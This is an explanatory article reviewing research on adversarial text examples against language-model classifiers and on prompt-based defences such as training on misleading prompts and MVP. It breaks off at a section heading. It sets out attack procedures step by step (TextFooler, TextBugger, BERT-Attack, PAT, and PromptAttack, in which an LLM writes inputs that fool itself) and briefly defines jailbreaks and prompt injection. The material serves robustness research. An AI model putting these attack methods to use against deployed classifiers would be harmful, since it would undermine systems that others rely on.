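# Using prompts to make pre-trained language models more robust to adversarial examples

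## What are adversarial examples in text, and where does the prompt come in?

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. Developers then adapt it to a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text, appear in many early experiments on this subject. Adapted models do very well on ordinary test data but make mistakes when someone deliberately changes a few letters or words in ways that would not trouble a human reader. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way so that the model's prediction becomes wrong while the correct label, as a human would judge it, stays the same.

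The prompt is what a developer places around the input to steer the model towards the task. It can be a half-finished sentence for the model to complete, an instruction, a few worked examples, or a string of unreadable learned numbers. Prompts became popular because they adapt a model with little or no training. They might also make the model harder to fool, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) still described this possibility as under-explored in *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement*.

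### Altering letters, words and sentences

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put the definition in symbols. Write F for the model, X for the original text and X′ for the altered one. The altered text is a valid adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning and grammar, and ε is the lowest closeness the attacker accepts.

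The second condition is an imperfect substitute for a human judge, who can't check every step of an automated attack. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mix of original and altered texts, the labels of the two versions agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs in an entailment task, where the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the first sentence is about a kid in a red hat who is running, and the attack changes the second from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The second sentence no longer follows from the first, so a model is right to change its answer.

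Swapping two letters can change how a model classifies a text. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The classifier labels it positive, but when "beautiful" is spelled "beuatiful", the label changes to negative. A typist could make the same error by accident. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes general robustness, which concerns accidental noise, from adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that someone has deliberately sought out to cause errors.

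Jin and colleagues change individual words. In a review that complains of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations", they replace "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances", and "totally" with "fully". The review is as negative as before, but an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) reverses its prediction.

Other attacks add or rewrite whole sentences. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a positive review calls a film predictable in the reassuring manner of a holiday carol. The attack changes "holiday" to "Christmas" and appends "but it's also one of the best movies I've ever seen". The classifier now predicts negative, although the added text is praise.

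### How the standard attacks work

The attacker's options depend on how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits texts and sees the answers, usually with a confidence score for each label. An attacker with no access can make examples against another model and hope they also fool the target. This works only sometimes. In tests by Jin and colleagues, two other models had about 85% accuracy on examples made against BERT from long film reviews, but 55 to 58% on entailment examples.

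TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, needs only the model's scores. It ranks the words in a text by importance, deleting each in turn and measuring how far the score of the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, meaning words with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model). It discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. If any remaining candidate flips the prediction, the attack uses the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves to the next word. On short film reviews, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed and 166 queries per review. Much of this drop depends on the ranking, since BERT still scored 68.3%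 when the words were picked at random.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, describe an attack with two versions. The white-box version ranks words by gradients, and the black-box version uses scores to find the important sentences and then the important words inside them. For each word, the attack tries five edits and keeps the most damaging. For "foolish", the edits are a stray space ("f oolish"), a lost letter ("folish"), a swap ("fooilsh"), a look-alike character ("fo0lish") and a word of similar meaning ("silly"). Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, use only the last of these, so their TextBugger scores don't measure robustness to typos.

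*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one language model to attack another. It ranks words by blanking them out one at a time, again reading only the target's scores. An ordinary copy of BERT then proposes replacements that fit the context. The original word stays visible to this copy, because if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. On long film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, with 454 queries per review. TextFooler cut it to 13.6% on the same data, but changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries.

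*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It can also swap a name for another of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. For each word, the attack finds the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, by an amount ΔP. It then computes the word's saliency S, the fall in that probability when an unknown token takes the word's place. The attack works through the words in descending order of ΔP × softmax(S), where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one. In one example, replacing only "funny" with "laughable" changed an LSTM's prediction for a review from 97% positive to 75% negative.

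Pruthi and colleagues introduced the attack that later papers call adversarial misspellings. It swaps letters, drops or adds one, or replaces one with a neighbouring key. The first and last letters stay the same, because people can usually still read a word when only its inner letters are scrambled. The attack also skips very common words and words under four letters. The attacker tries each permitted edit until one changes the model's prediction. A single edit cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%.

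### AdvGLUE, a test set checked by people

Running a search like these against every model is slow, and the altered texts may no longer match their labels. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually shortened to AdvGLUE, instead provides a fixed set of adversarial examples. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests: one on sentiment, one on duplicate questions and three on inference between sentences. The examples come from fourteen attack methods, including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

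Wang and colleagues filtered the word-level attacks and most of the sentence-level ones in several steps. They generated examples against each of three surrogate models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas), kept those that also fooled the other two, and dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five crowd workers who had passed a training round then labelled each remaining example, which stayed only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. The filtering discarded roughly nine candidates in ten. Examples from hand-written test suites, and distractions such as a meaningless link pasted after a question, skipped the crowd labelling because their labels were already safe by construction or by earlier annotation. Some of the hand-written items are not altered versions of anything, so AdvGLUE is a little broader than the definition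 above.

The hidden test set has 4,978 examples, and a smaller set is public. Every model tried in 2021 scored poorly on it. ELECTRA, another pre-trained model, fell from an average of 93.16 on GLUE to 41.69, below RoBERTa's 50.21, although nobody had generated examples against ELECTRA.

AdvGLUE is a static test set whose examples predate the model being tested. A good score therefore shows that attacks on other models fail to transfer to this one, which is useful but much weaker evidence than withstanding a new search for adversarial examples against the model itself. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and runs the search against the whole defended system. Such tests matter in practice because, as Yang and colleagues point out, black-box attacks can still break defences that detect suspicious inputs if the attacker treats the detector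 and the model as one target.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. If all of them come from the same sample, and inputs that the model already gets wrong stay wrong, then

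robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Yang and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler on 200 short film reviews and reported an attack success rate of 48.35%. With a clean accuracy of 90.0% on the attacked sample, robust accuracy is 90.0 × (1 − 0.4835) = 46.5%, the figure they print. In whole reviews, BERT gets about 180 of the 200 right, the attack flips about 87 of those, and 93 survive. (Their clean accuracy on the full test set is 89.6%, which is why plugging that number in gives a slightly different answer.)

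Two papers can both report results "under TextFooler" but use attacks of very different strength. In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues allowed TextFooler only five replacements per word, to reduce bad substitutions. They say that with the original 50, the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time, which would leave robust accuracy on this sample under 9%.

A fourth measure, the relative drop, is the drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial inputs, divided by clean accuracy. Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) use it in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* to measure how far clean accuracy misleads readers about performance on adversarial inputs. That is a reasonable aim, but a model with higher adversarial accuracy can also have a larger relative drop. In the AdvGLUE results of Wang and colleagues, this is true of RoBERTa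 trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, which goes from 92.28 to 50.47, while plain RoBERTa goes from 91.44 to 50.21.

| Model | Clean score | AdvGLUE score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 45.1% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 45.3% |

FreeLB scores higher on adversarial inputs but has a larger relative drop, because it started from a higher clean score. The gaps here are too small to support a conclusion. Relative drop becomes seriously misleading when clean scores differ a lot, as they often do between a model trained on a few dozen examples and one trained on thousands. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that labels every review "positive" has a relative drop of zero on a balanced test set.

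### Ordinary adversarial training

The usual benchmark for a new defence is adversarial training: train the model on altered inputs, with their original labels, so that it learns to resist them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues distinguish an explicit and an implicit form. In the explicit form the developer runs an attack on the training data and adds the resulting texts to the training set. In the implicit form no altered text ever exists. The training program shifts the embeddings of the input slightly, in the direction that raises the model's error most, and trains on the shifted version:

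minimise over θ the average of max L(f(e(x) + δ; θ), y), taken over all shifts δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Here e(x) is the embedded input, y its label, θ the model's weights, L the error and r the largest shift allowed. Raman and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with a single gradient step. Methods such as FreeLB take several smaller steps, which requires more computation. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) similarly distinguishes white-box training, which builds the perturbation into a particular model's error function, from black-box training on adversarial samples.

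Both forms take a lot of computation. Raman and colleagues put earlier adversarial training methods at 5 to 10 times the computation of standard training, and Yang and colleagues generated explicit examples for only a quarter of their training data because generation is so slow.

The benefit of adversarial training varies widely. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler examples added, and its accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Yang and colleagues used a milder version of TextFooler and found that adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 46.5% to 52.0% on short reviews and from 16.5% to 58.0% on long ones, though clean accuracy on the long reviews fell from 93.7% to 91.0%. Pruthi and colleagues tested typos. A one-letter swap cut BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, and adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%, while a separate word recogniser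 that corrects the spelling before the text reaches the classifier raised it to 88.3%. So when a prompting method beats adversarial training, it matters which version it beat and against what attack.

### One review, four ways of using a model

The review about relentless, beautiful darkness can reach a label by four routes, and the prompt plays a different part in each.

In head fine-tuning, the model receives the review without a prompt. It condenses the review into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and a new classifier on top converts that vector into positive and negative scores. The classifier starts from random values, so it contains no information about language or films until training adjusts it together with the rest of the model. This was the standard method for years, and Raman and colleagues use it as their baseline.

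Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the model's own word predictions instead of a new classifier. The developer adds a prompt template, such as "This movie is" followed by a blank, and the model predicts the missing word, as it learned to do in pre-training. Certain answer words stand for the labels, a mapping that many papers call the verbalizer. Raman and colleagues give "great", "good" and "amazing" as possible answers for positive, and Nookala and colleagues use the pair "great" and "terrible". When a label has several answer words, the method of Raman and colleagues takes the highest-scoring one, averages that score over all the templates in use, and predicts the label with the highest average. Training adjusts the whole model, as in head fine-tuning.

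A soft prompt, or prefix, replaces the written template with trainable vectors that don't correspond to words. These vectors go before the embedded review or in every layer of the network, while the model's weights stay frozen. Twenty such vectors at the input of BERT-base would contain 15,360 trainable numbers, compared with the model's 110 million weights.

In-context learning involves no training. The developer writes an instruction ("Decide whether this review is positive or negative"), perhaps adds a few labeled reviews as demonstrations, and puts the new review at the end. The model continues the text with an answer.

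| Way of using the model | What training changes | What an attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Head fine-tuning | The whole model and the new classifier | The review |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The whole model; the template stays as written | The review, but not the template around it |
| Soft prompt | Only the prefix vectors | The review, but not the prefix |
| In-context learning | Nothing | The review, and also the instruction or demonstrations if outsiders can write to them |

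The last column assumes that the developer controls the prompt, but not that the prompt is secret or that the attacker can ignore it. Each query in a TextFooler attack passes through the template or prefix before reaching the model, so the search looks for words that work despite the prompt. An attacker with access to the weights can also compute gradients through a soft prompt.

In these experiments, the attacker changes the input but not the task, and the model's answer is marked against a correct label. Tampering with the instruction instead, for example by misspelling it, is a different test. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, two kinds of attack on chat models, differ even more. A jailbreak is a request worded to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection plants a command in material the model handles for a user, such as a web page or an email,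 so that the model follows that command instead of the user's. Neither attack has to preserve a correct label, so a good AdvGLUE score is little evidence of safety against them. A film review with "beautiful" misspelled as "beuatiful" is an adversarial example if the typo flips the model's verdict, whereas ending the review with an order to answer "positive" would be a prompt injection.

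## How can misleading prompts expose a model's weaknesses and help to repair them?

Prompts normally help a model with its task, but Yang and colleagues write prompts that mislead it. They blank out some words of a text, add a sentence that contradicts the correct label, and give the result to a pre-trained language model. When the model fills in the blanks, the new text is a candidate adversarial example. A developer can also have the model turn the prompt into an embedding without filling in the blanks, then use that embedding to train a more robust classifier.

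Developers fine-tune many classifiers from the same few pre-trained models, so a classifier may inherit weaknesses from the model it was built on. Anyone can download a pre-trained model such as BERT, so an attacker can search it for any weaknesses the classifier inherited without needing access to the classifier.

The work first appeared as a 2022 preprint. The journal version, *A prompt-based approach to adversarial example generation and robustness enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), adds more models, more attacks and a rival defence. The attack's success rates against BERT are the same in both versions, but the defence's results differ, and on two of the three tasks they are noticeably worse in the journal version.

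### Building an altered text

Take the positive review "You watch for that sense of openness, the little surprises." The attack, which Yang and colleagues call PAT, blanks out 15% of the words at random. Suppose "the" is one of them. PAT then puts a false statement in front (the "trigger"):

> It is a bad movie, You watch for that sense of openness, ___ little surprises.

An ordinary copy of BERT fills the blank. The rest of the review makes words that fit the grammar more likely, and the false statement does the same for words that go with bad films. A filter that uses WordNet's lists of antonyms stops BERT from choosing the opposite of the original word, since replacing "good" with "bad" would change the label. PAT then deletes the false statement, which leaves "You watch for that sense of openness, of little surprises."

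This version flips the classifier's prediction to negative. TextFooler failed on the same review because it only tries near-synonyms, and "of" is not a synonym of "the".

For a negative review, the false statement is "It is a good movie". In the entailment task, PAT blanks out words only in the second sentence and misstates how the two sentences are related. The prompt joins them with "is contradictory with:" if the first implies the second, and with "implying that:" if they contradict each other. A neutral pair can take either. The attacker has to know the correct label in advance, but anyone who can read the text can work it out. The false statement is removed before the text reaches the classifier, unlike the universal triggers that other researchers have found in pre-trained models, which stay in the input.

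PAT builds 50 prompts for each text, with different random blanks. TextFooler needs the target's scores at every step, whereas PAT can generate all its candidates without querying the target. This helps an attacker with limited access, who must still find out which candidates work. The preprint does not state explicitly when an attack counts as successful. If one working candidate is enough, as seems likely, the attacker may need up to 50 queries, and someone who could submit only one text would succeed less often than the published rates suggest.

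PAT can also add a sentence. Having BERT fill a long row of blanks could change the meaning, because BERT would have little context to work from. So GPT-2 first writes a continuation without any false statement. Replacing the final full stop with a comma helps by making the text look unfinished. PAT then runs the word-level attack on the longer text.

Yang and colleagues also trained the copy of BERT that fills the blanks. They took fewer than 500 adversarial examples made by TextFooler, blanked out the words that TextFooler had changed, added the false statement and trained BERT to predict TextFooler's replacements. This makes PAT considerably stronger but loses some of its advantage in access, since someone has to run TextFooler against a model first.

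### Success rates and fluency

Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 randomly chosen items from each of three datasets: short film reviews (MR), long film reviews (IMDB) and entailment pairs (SNLI). They measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives each word after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 400 means that GPT-2 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it had to pick from 400 equally likely ones, so lower values suggest more natural text. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, with perplexity in brackets.

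| Attack | Short reviews | Long reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 48.4% (600) | 82.6% (192) | 69.9% (1,023) |
| PAT, word changes | 43.0% (396) | 30.3% (94) | 66.3% (456) |
| PAT with training, word changes | 55.3% (590) | 53.5% (148) | 84.0% (602) |
| PAT, added sentence | 39.4% (82) | 38.0% (90) | 51.1% (45) |
| PAT with training, added sentence | 57.5% (109) | 52.4% (141) | 75.6% (36) |

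Without training, PAT comes close to TextFooler on short texts but falls far behind on long reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on long reviews to the position of the false statement, because the statement has little influence on words hundreds of places away. Placing the blanks at random probably matters too. A long review contains plenty of evidence for its label, and TextFooler can keep replacing the most important words until the prediction flips, whereas PAT picks words without regard to their importance.

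PAT's texts are clearly more fluent by this measure, but the very low perplexities in the last two rows are partly due to using GPT-2 both to write the added sentences and to score them, since a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. Training PAT on TextFooler's examples raised the perplexity of its word changes, which makes sense given how awkward those examples are.

The journal version allows a comparison with two more attacks. SemPSO, which searches for damaging combinations of word swaps with a particle-swarm algorithm, succeeded against BERT on 73.6% of short reviews, 92.5% of long ones and 71.1% of entailment pairs. BERT-Attack reached 49.0%, 80.2% and 59.8%. Untrained PAT therefore beats BERT-Attack only on entailment. (The article also changes PAT's perplexity on entailment from 456.09 to 127.82 and prints 456.09 for SemPSO instead. One of the two versions presumably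 has a copying error, though PAT is more fluent than TextFooler either way.)

PAT's best feature may be that it finds examples other attacks miss. In the preprint, TextFooler failed on 50.65% of the short reviews on which PAT succeeded against BERT. Yang and colleagues report 19.35% for a similar measure in the journal version, probably because an example now counts only if three other attacks missed it, instead of one. This contribution is smaller, but a developer who tests a model only with synonym swaps would still miss these failures.

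### Does the false statement reveal inherited weaknesses?

The results give only limited support to the idea that PAT exploits flaws inherited from pre-training. Yang and colleagues also attacked a BiLSTM, an older network that reads text in both directions and was not fine-tuned from BERT. If PAT relied on flaws inherited from BERT, it should do much worse against this model. It succeeded on 42.0% of short reviews, 38.5% of long reviews and 64.9% of entailment pairs, which is similar to its success against BERT, and higher on long reviews. Yang and colleagues count this as evidence that the examples transfer well. It also suggests that many of them exploit weaknesses that text classifiers share, whatever their origin. The comparison isn't decisive because the BiLSTM is more fragile in general. TextFooler fooled it on 69.7% of short reviews, against 48.4% for BERT.

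A more direct test would be to run PAT without the false statement, or with a true one, but the preprint reports neither. Fifty random rewrites of a review, each with 15% of the words blanked out and refilled, would surely flip some predictions without any misleading text, so it is unclear how much of the 43.0% success rate on short reviews is due to the false statement.

Yang and colleagues did try different wordings of it on short reviews:

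| Pair of statements | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| "It is a good movie." / "It is a bad movie." | 43.0% |
| "It is a funny movie." / "It is a boring movie." | 37.4% |
| "I like the movie so much." / "I hate the movie so much." | 35.7% |
| "I think it is funny." / "I think it is boring." | 34.6% |

They conclude that prompt design deserves study, because statements with similar meanings gave different results. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. BERT classified roughly 180 of the 200 reviews correctly to begin with, so the gap between the best and worst wording is about 15 reviews. With a sample of that size, each success rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points, and the random choice of blanks adds more variation. The main experiment used the best wording, so selection may have made the headline figure a little high.

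### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

PAT is more likely than TextFooler to change a text's meaning, because its false statement pushes every replacement towards the opposite label. If the meaning changes enough, the classifier is right to change its answer. The antonym filter catches only direct opposites, but other replacements can also change a review's verdict.

Some of the printed examples are fine. "Of little surprises" is as positive as "the little surprises". The journal version adds a long review of a film called *Evil Ed*. The writer calls the sound rubbish and the dubbing crap, then says "however, i can't help but love this film dearly". The altered version replaces "however" with "yes", turns a full stop into a comma and adds a "but" near the end. The writer still loves and recommends the film, but the classifier's answer changes from positive to negative. This convincing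 adversarial example is useful to a developer because it suggests that the classifier relied on small connecting words to weigh the complaints against the praise.

In another example, the change makes a review ungrammatical, but a reader would still call it negative. The original complains that a film should have "been fleshed out a little more", and the altered version says it should have "been thinking going a little more".

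Two other examples are doubtful. In the entailment task, the first sentence describes a guy riding a motorcycle near junk cars, and PAT changes the second from "A man is riding a motorcycle" to "A young, riding a motorcycle", which is ungrammatical. If it means that a young person is riding, the correct label arguably changes from entailment to neutral, because the first sentence gives no age. The classifier predicts "contradiction", which is wrong whether the correct label is entailment or neutral, but the example no longer meets the definition of an adversarial example. TextFooler's version of the same pair only replaces "motorcycle" with "motorbike".

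The other doubtful case is a negative review that complains of boredom. GPT-2 continues it with "it's hard to think of a better way to describe it", and PAT then changes "describe" to "like". The result is muddled, and a reader could take it as a compliment. The filter allows the change because "like" is not an antonym of "describe", and the prompt "It is a good movie" would make such a word more likely.

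These five examples were chosen for print, so they can't be used to estimate how often PAT's examples are invalid, and the preprint has no human labels that would allow an estimate. The journal version adds an automatic similarity score. In attacks on BERT with short reviews, PAT scores 97.9 and TextFooler 99.9. Every attack on BERT scores above 93 on every task, so the measure hardly separates them. A high score also doesn't rule out a changed label, because changing one word in a long sentence can change its label, as with "describe" and "like". PAT's success rates should therefore be read as upper limits on how often it finds a true adversarial example.

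### Turning the prompt into training material

Explicit adversarial training has to generate altered texts first, which is slow even at a few seconds each. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, so altering each pair once, at three seconds per pair, would take about 19 days on one machine.

Yang and colleagues avoid this step. In PAT, BERT first computes an internal representation of the misleading prompt and then decodes it into words. The training method uses the representation and skips the decoding. Nobody has to fill blanks, filter antonyms or check whether a candidate fools the classifier. For each training text x, the program adds the false statement and blanks out a few words to get the prompt x_p, then computes the embeddings f(x) and f(x_p). The model learns by minimising

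L = αL_o + (1 − α)L_p,

L_p = (1/|X|) Σ ‖f(x_p) − f(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over all texts in the training set X. L_o is the ordinary classification error, and L_p is the average squared distance between a text's embedding and that of its misleading prompt. The number α sets the balance between them. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 for short reviews and entailment and 0.2 for long reviews.

A short calculation shows why small distances should help. Suppose the classifier on top of the embedding is linear and answers "positive" when the score s(x) = w·f(x) + b is above zero. If an attacker changes x to x′, the score changes by at most ‖w‖ × ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖. The prediction therefore cannot flip as long as

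‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < |s(x)| / ‖w‖.

L_p works on the left side by pulling the embeddings of altered inputs towards that of the original. L_o works on the right side by keeping positive and negative texts well apart.

Neither L_o nor L_p is enough alone. Training with only L_o is standard fine-tuning. If only L_p were used, the model could send every text to the same point, which would make all distances zero and L_p perfect, but the classifier would give the same answer to everything. L_o penalizes this collapse. With two equally common labels, a classifier that can't tell texts apart has an L_o of at least log 2, or about 0.693, so at α = 0.1 the total loss is about 0.069. A model that separates the labels fairly well, with L_o at 0.3, has a lower total only if L_p stays below about 0.044. With such a small α, the embeddings must therefore barely move when the false statement appears.

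A low L_p also does not prove that a model is robust. Halving all the embeddings and doubling w leaves L_o and every prediction unchanged but cuts L_p to a quarter of its value. In practice, fine-tuning limits this kind of shrinking because it starts from sensible pre-trained weights and is usually brief, but the model still has to be tested under attack to find out whether the training worked.

The method resembles the implicit form of adversarial training, in which the program shifts embeddings in the direction that raises the error most. Here a sentence written by a person determines the direction of the shift. This adds little computation, since each training step processes two texts instead of one, but it is also less exact. The embedding of a prompt with gaps and a false statement stands in for the embeddings of the texts an attacker would submit, which contain neither gaps nor such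 a statement. The preprint doesn't measure how close these embeddings are.

The preprint also doesn't show which part of the prompt improves robustness. Training a model to give similar embeddings to a text with and without some of its words might improve robustness by itself. A version with the blanks but no false statement would show whether it does, but the preprint doesn't include one.

Feifei Ma, one of the researchers, gave a simpler account in Newswise's *New prompt-based technique to enhance AI security* (2024), saying that malicious prompts first identify vulnerabilities and then serve as training data. This is roughly right, but it suggests that training concentrates on prompts that have exposed a weakness. In the preprint, every training text gets a misleading prompt, whether or not the attack would succeed. The protection from "cyber threats" promised in the press release is also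 a much broader claim than protection from altered film reviews.

### How much more robust does the model become?

The preprint compares BERT after standard training, after adversarial training on explicit examples, and after training on misleading prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, TextFooler | Robust accuracy, PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
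| Short reviews | Standard | 89.6 | 46.5 | 51.0 |
| Short reviews | Adversarial | 88.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Short reviews | Misleading prompts | 89.5 | 62.5 | 56.5 |
| Long reviews | Standard | 93.7 | 16.5 | 65.0 |
| Long reviews | Adversarial | 91.0 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Long reviews | Misleading prompts | 92.2 | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| Entailment | Standard | 86.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| Entailment | Adversarial | 82.5 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
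| Entailment | Misleading prompts | 84.8 | 50.5 | 44.5 |

Training on misleading prompts gives the highest robust accuracy in every comparison. It beats adversarial training by 9 to 11 points against TextFooler and loses less clean accuracy. The TextFooler results matter more than the PAT results because PAT uses the same kind of prompt as the training, which favours the defence. TextFooler chooses words in a completely different way, and the improvement over standard training is larger against it than against PAT on all three tasks.

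Another advantage is that the finished classifier contains no extra component. The misleading prompts are not used after training, so an attacker has no detector or secret template to get around, and TextFooler can search the defended model directly for weaknesses.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. With 200 test items, a robust accuracy of 62.5% has a margin of error of nearly seven points. The 10.5-point lead over adversarial training on short reviews amounts to 21 reviews. If the two results came from separate samples, that lead would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and the 9-point lead on long reviews would be slightly too small. Comparing both models on the same reviews should make the test somewhat more sensitive. The lead over standard training, 16 points on short reviews and about 50 on long ones, is unlikely to be due to chance. However,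 the preprint gives only one result per setting, with no repeated training runs to show how much the numbers vary.

Restricting TextFooler to five replacements per word is more worrying. Yang and colleagues don't report how the defended models perform against the full version, which tries up to 50. A defence may remove the few most effective substitutions for each word but leave weaker ones that a longer search would find, in which case the gain would shrink as the attacker tried more candidates. The tests can't rule this out, so the 62.5% accuracy against this deliberately weakened attack isn't an estimate of accuracy against a determined attacker.

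The baseline also had explicit examples for only a quarter of the training data, while the new method used misleading prompts for all of it. This makes the comparison a poor test of which kind of training material works better, because adversarial training with four times as many examples might have closed some of the gap or lost more clean accuracy. The comparison is reasonable for a developer with a fixed budget of computing time, although the preprint gives no timings to show that the budgets were equal.

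### The journal version's smaller gains

Yang and colleagues describe the training in the journal version as a "minimax-style" method. The term usually means repeatedly finding the input that most damages the current model's performance and training the model to resist it. On short reviews and entailment, BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler is about seven points lower in the journal version than in the preprint, although one would expect such training to produce a more robust model than a fixed false statement would. The best competitor in the journal version, shown in the last column, is in all three cases ASCC, a defence that trains on mixtures of the embeddings of synonyms.

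| Task | Misleading prompts, preprint | Misleading prompts, journal | ASCC, journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 62.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| Long reviews | 67.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| Entailment | 50.5% | 43.9% | 41.5% |

Explicit adversarial training scored almost the same under TextFooler as before, but the lead over it shrinks from 10.5 to 3.4 points on short reviews and from 11.0 to 4.4 on entailment. The unchanged attack results suggest that the sample is still 200 items. If so, 3.4 points is about seven reviews, too few to distinguish from chance. Robust accuracy on entailment under PAT also drops from 44.5% to 34.6%.

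The apparent improvement on long reviews is probably a mistake. The article gives a clean accuracy of 92.2% and an attack success rate of 26.8%, which imply a robust accuracy of about 67.5%, close to the preprint's 67.0%. A robust accuracy of 71.3% would require a clean accuracy of 97.4% on the attacked sample, but the article's results for the same model under other attacks imply 92 to 93%. A few other entries in the table have similar problems. For example, the robust accuracies of the two competing defences on long reviews with RoBERTa are about nine points lower than their success rates imply. The success rates are safer to compare.

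Still, the journal version strengthens the case by testing BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks with four attacks. Training on misleading prompts gives the highest robust accuracy in all 24 combinations. The combinations share models and test sets, so they are not independent, but a method with no real advantage would be unlikely to rank first in all of them. The margins vary a great deal. For BERT on short reviews, robust accuracy under the SemPSO attack is 30.6%, compared with 24.1% after standard training, so a stronger attack still defeats the defence on most reviews.

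Training on misleading prompts works best for RoBERTa on long reviews. TextFooler succeeds on 79.1% of these reviews after standard training, 37.1% after adversarial training, 36.3% with ASCC and 7.9% after training on misleading prompts. It is not clear from the tables why RoBERTa gains so much more than BERT, against which the same attack still succeeds 26.8% of the time.

Clean accuracy drops slightly more in the journal version than in the preprint, where the loss was always under two points. In the journal version, BERT loses 2.8 points on entailment and RoBERTa loses 2.8 points on short reviews.

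### Later attacks that use a model's own predictions

As of October 2026, nobody outside the original group seems to have published a rerun of the defence, so the main check on the preprint is still the same group's journal version. Later research has mostly taken up the idea of using prompts to attack models.

*An LLM Can Fool Itself*, a 2024 conference paper, adapts this approach to large language models that follow instructions. The attacker can ask such a model for damaging words directly, without using a false statement to elicit them. PromptAttack gives the model a prompt with three parts: the original text with its correct label, a request for a new version that keeps the meaning but makes the model itself answer wrongly, and guidance on how to alter letters, words or sentences. The model then receives the adversarial example it has written as input. PAT had to use a separate copy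 of BERT and assume that the classifier shared its weaknesses, but PromptAttack doesn't need this assumption because the same model writes the example and is attacked with it. PromptAttack also asks for the meaning to stay the same, whereas PAT's false statement pushes the text away from its correct label and leaves the antonym filter to limit changes in meaning. The model may still fail to preserve the meaning when asked, so someone has to check the results.

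The advantage in fluency has held up better than the claim about inherited flaws. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ways of altering text, with examples from search systems, reward models (which score other models' answers) and generative language models. HotFlip and GCG, which use gradients to choose replacements, tend to produce nonsense. Replacements suggested by a model that predicts masked words are much more readable and still lead to successful attacks.

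## Why can fine-tuning through a prompt be more robust than adding a classifier?

Model-tuning Via Prompts (MVP) is a form of prompt-based fine-tuning. It uses ordinary, helpful prompts that stay in the finished system, unlike the misleading prompts of Yang and colleagues. Raman and colleagues, who presented the method at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, found that it makes models considerably more robust to adversarial examples than head fine-tuning does, even without adversarial training.

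The parts of MVP were not new. Other researchers had already used prompts to fine-tune whole models on a handful of examples, or to train on full training sets while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Raman and colleagues believe that nobody had fine-tuned a whole model this way on a full training set because doing so hardly improves clean accuracy, and nobody had yet looked at robustness.

### From word scores to a label

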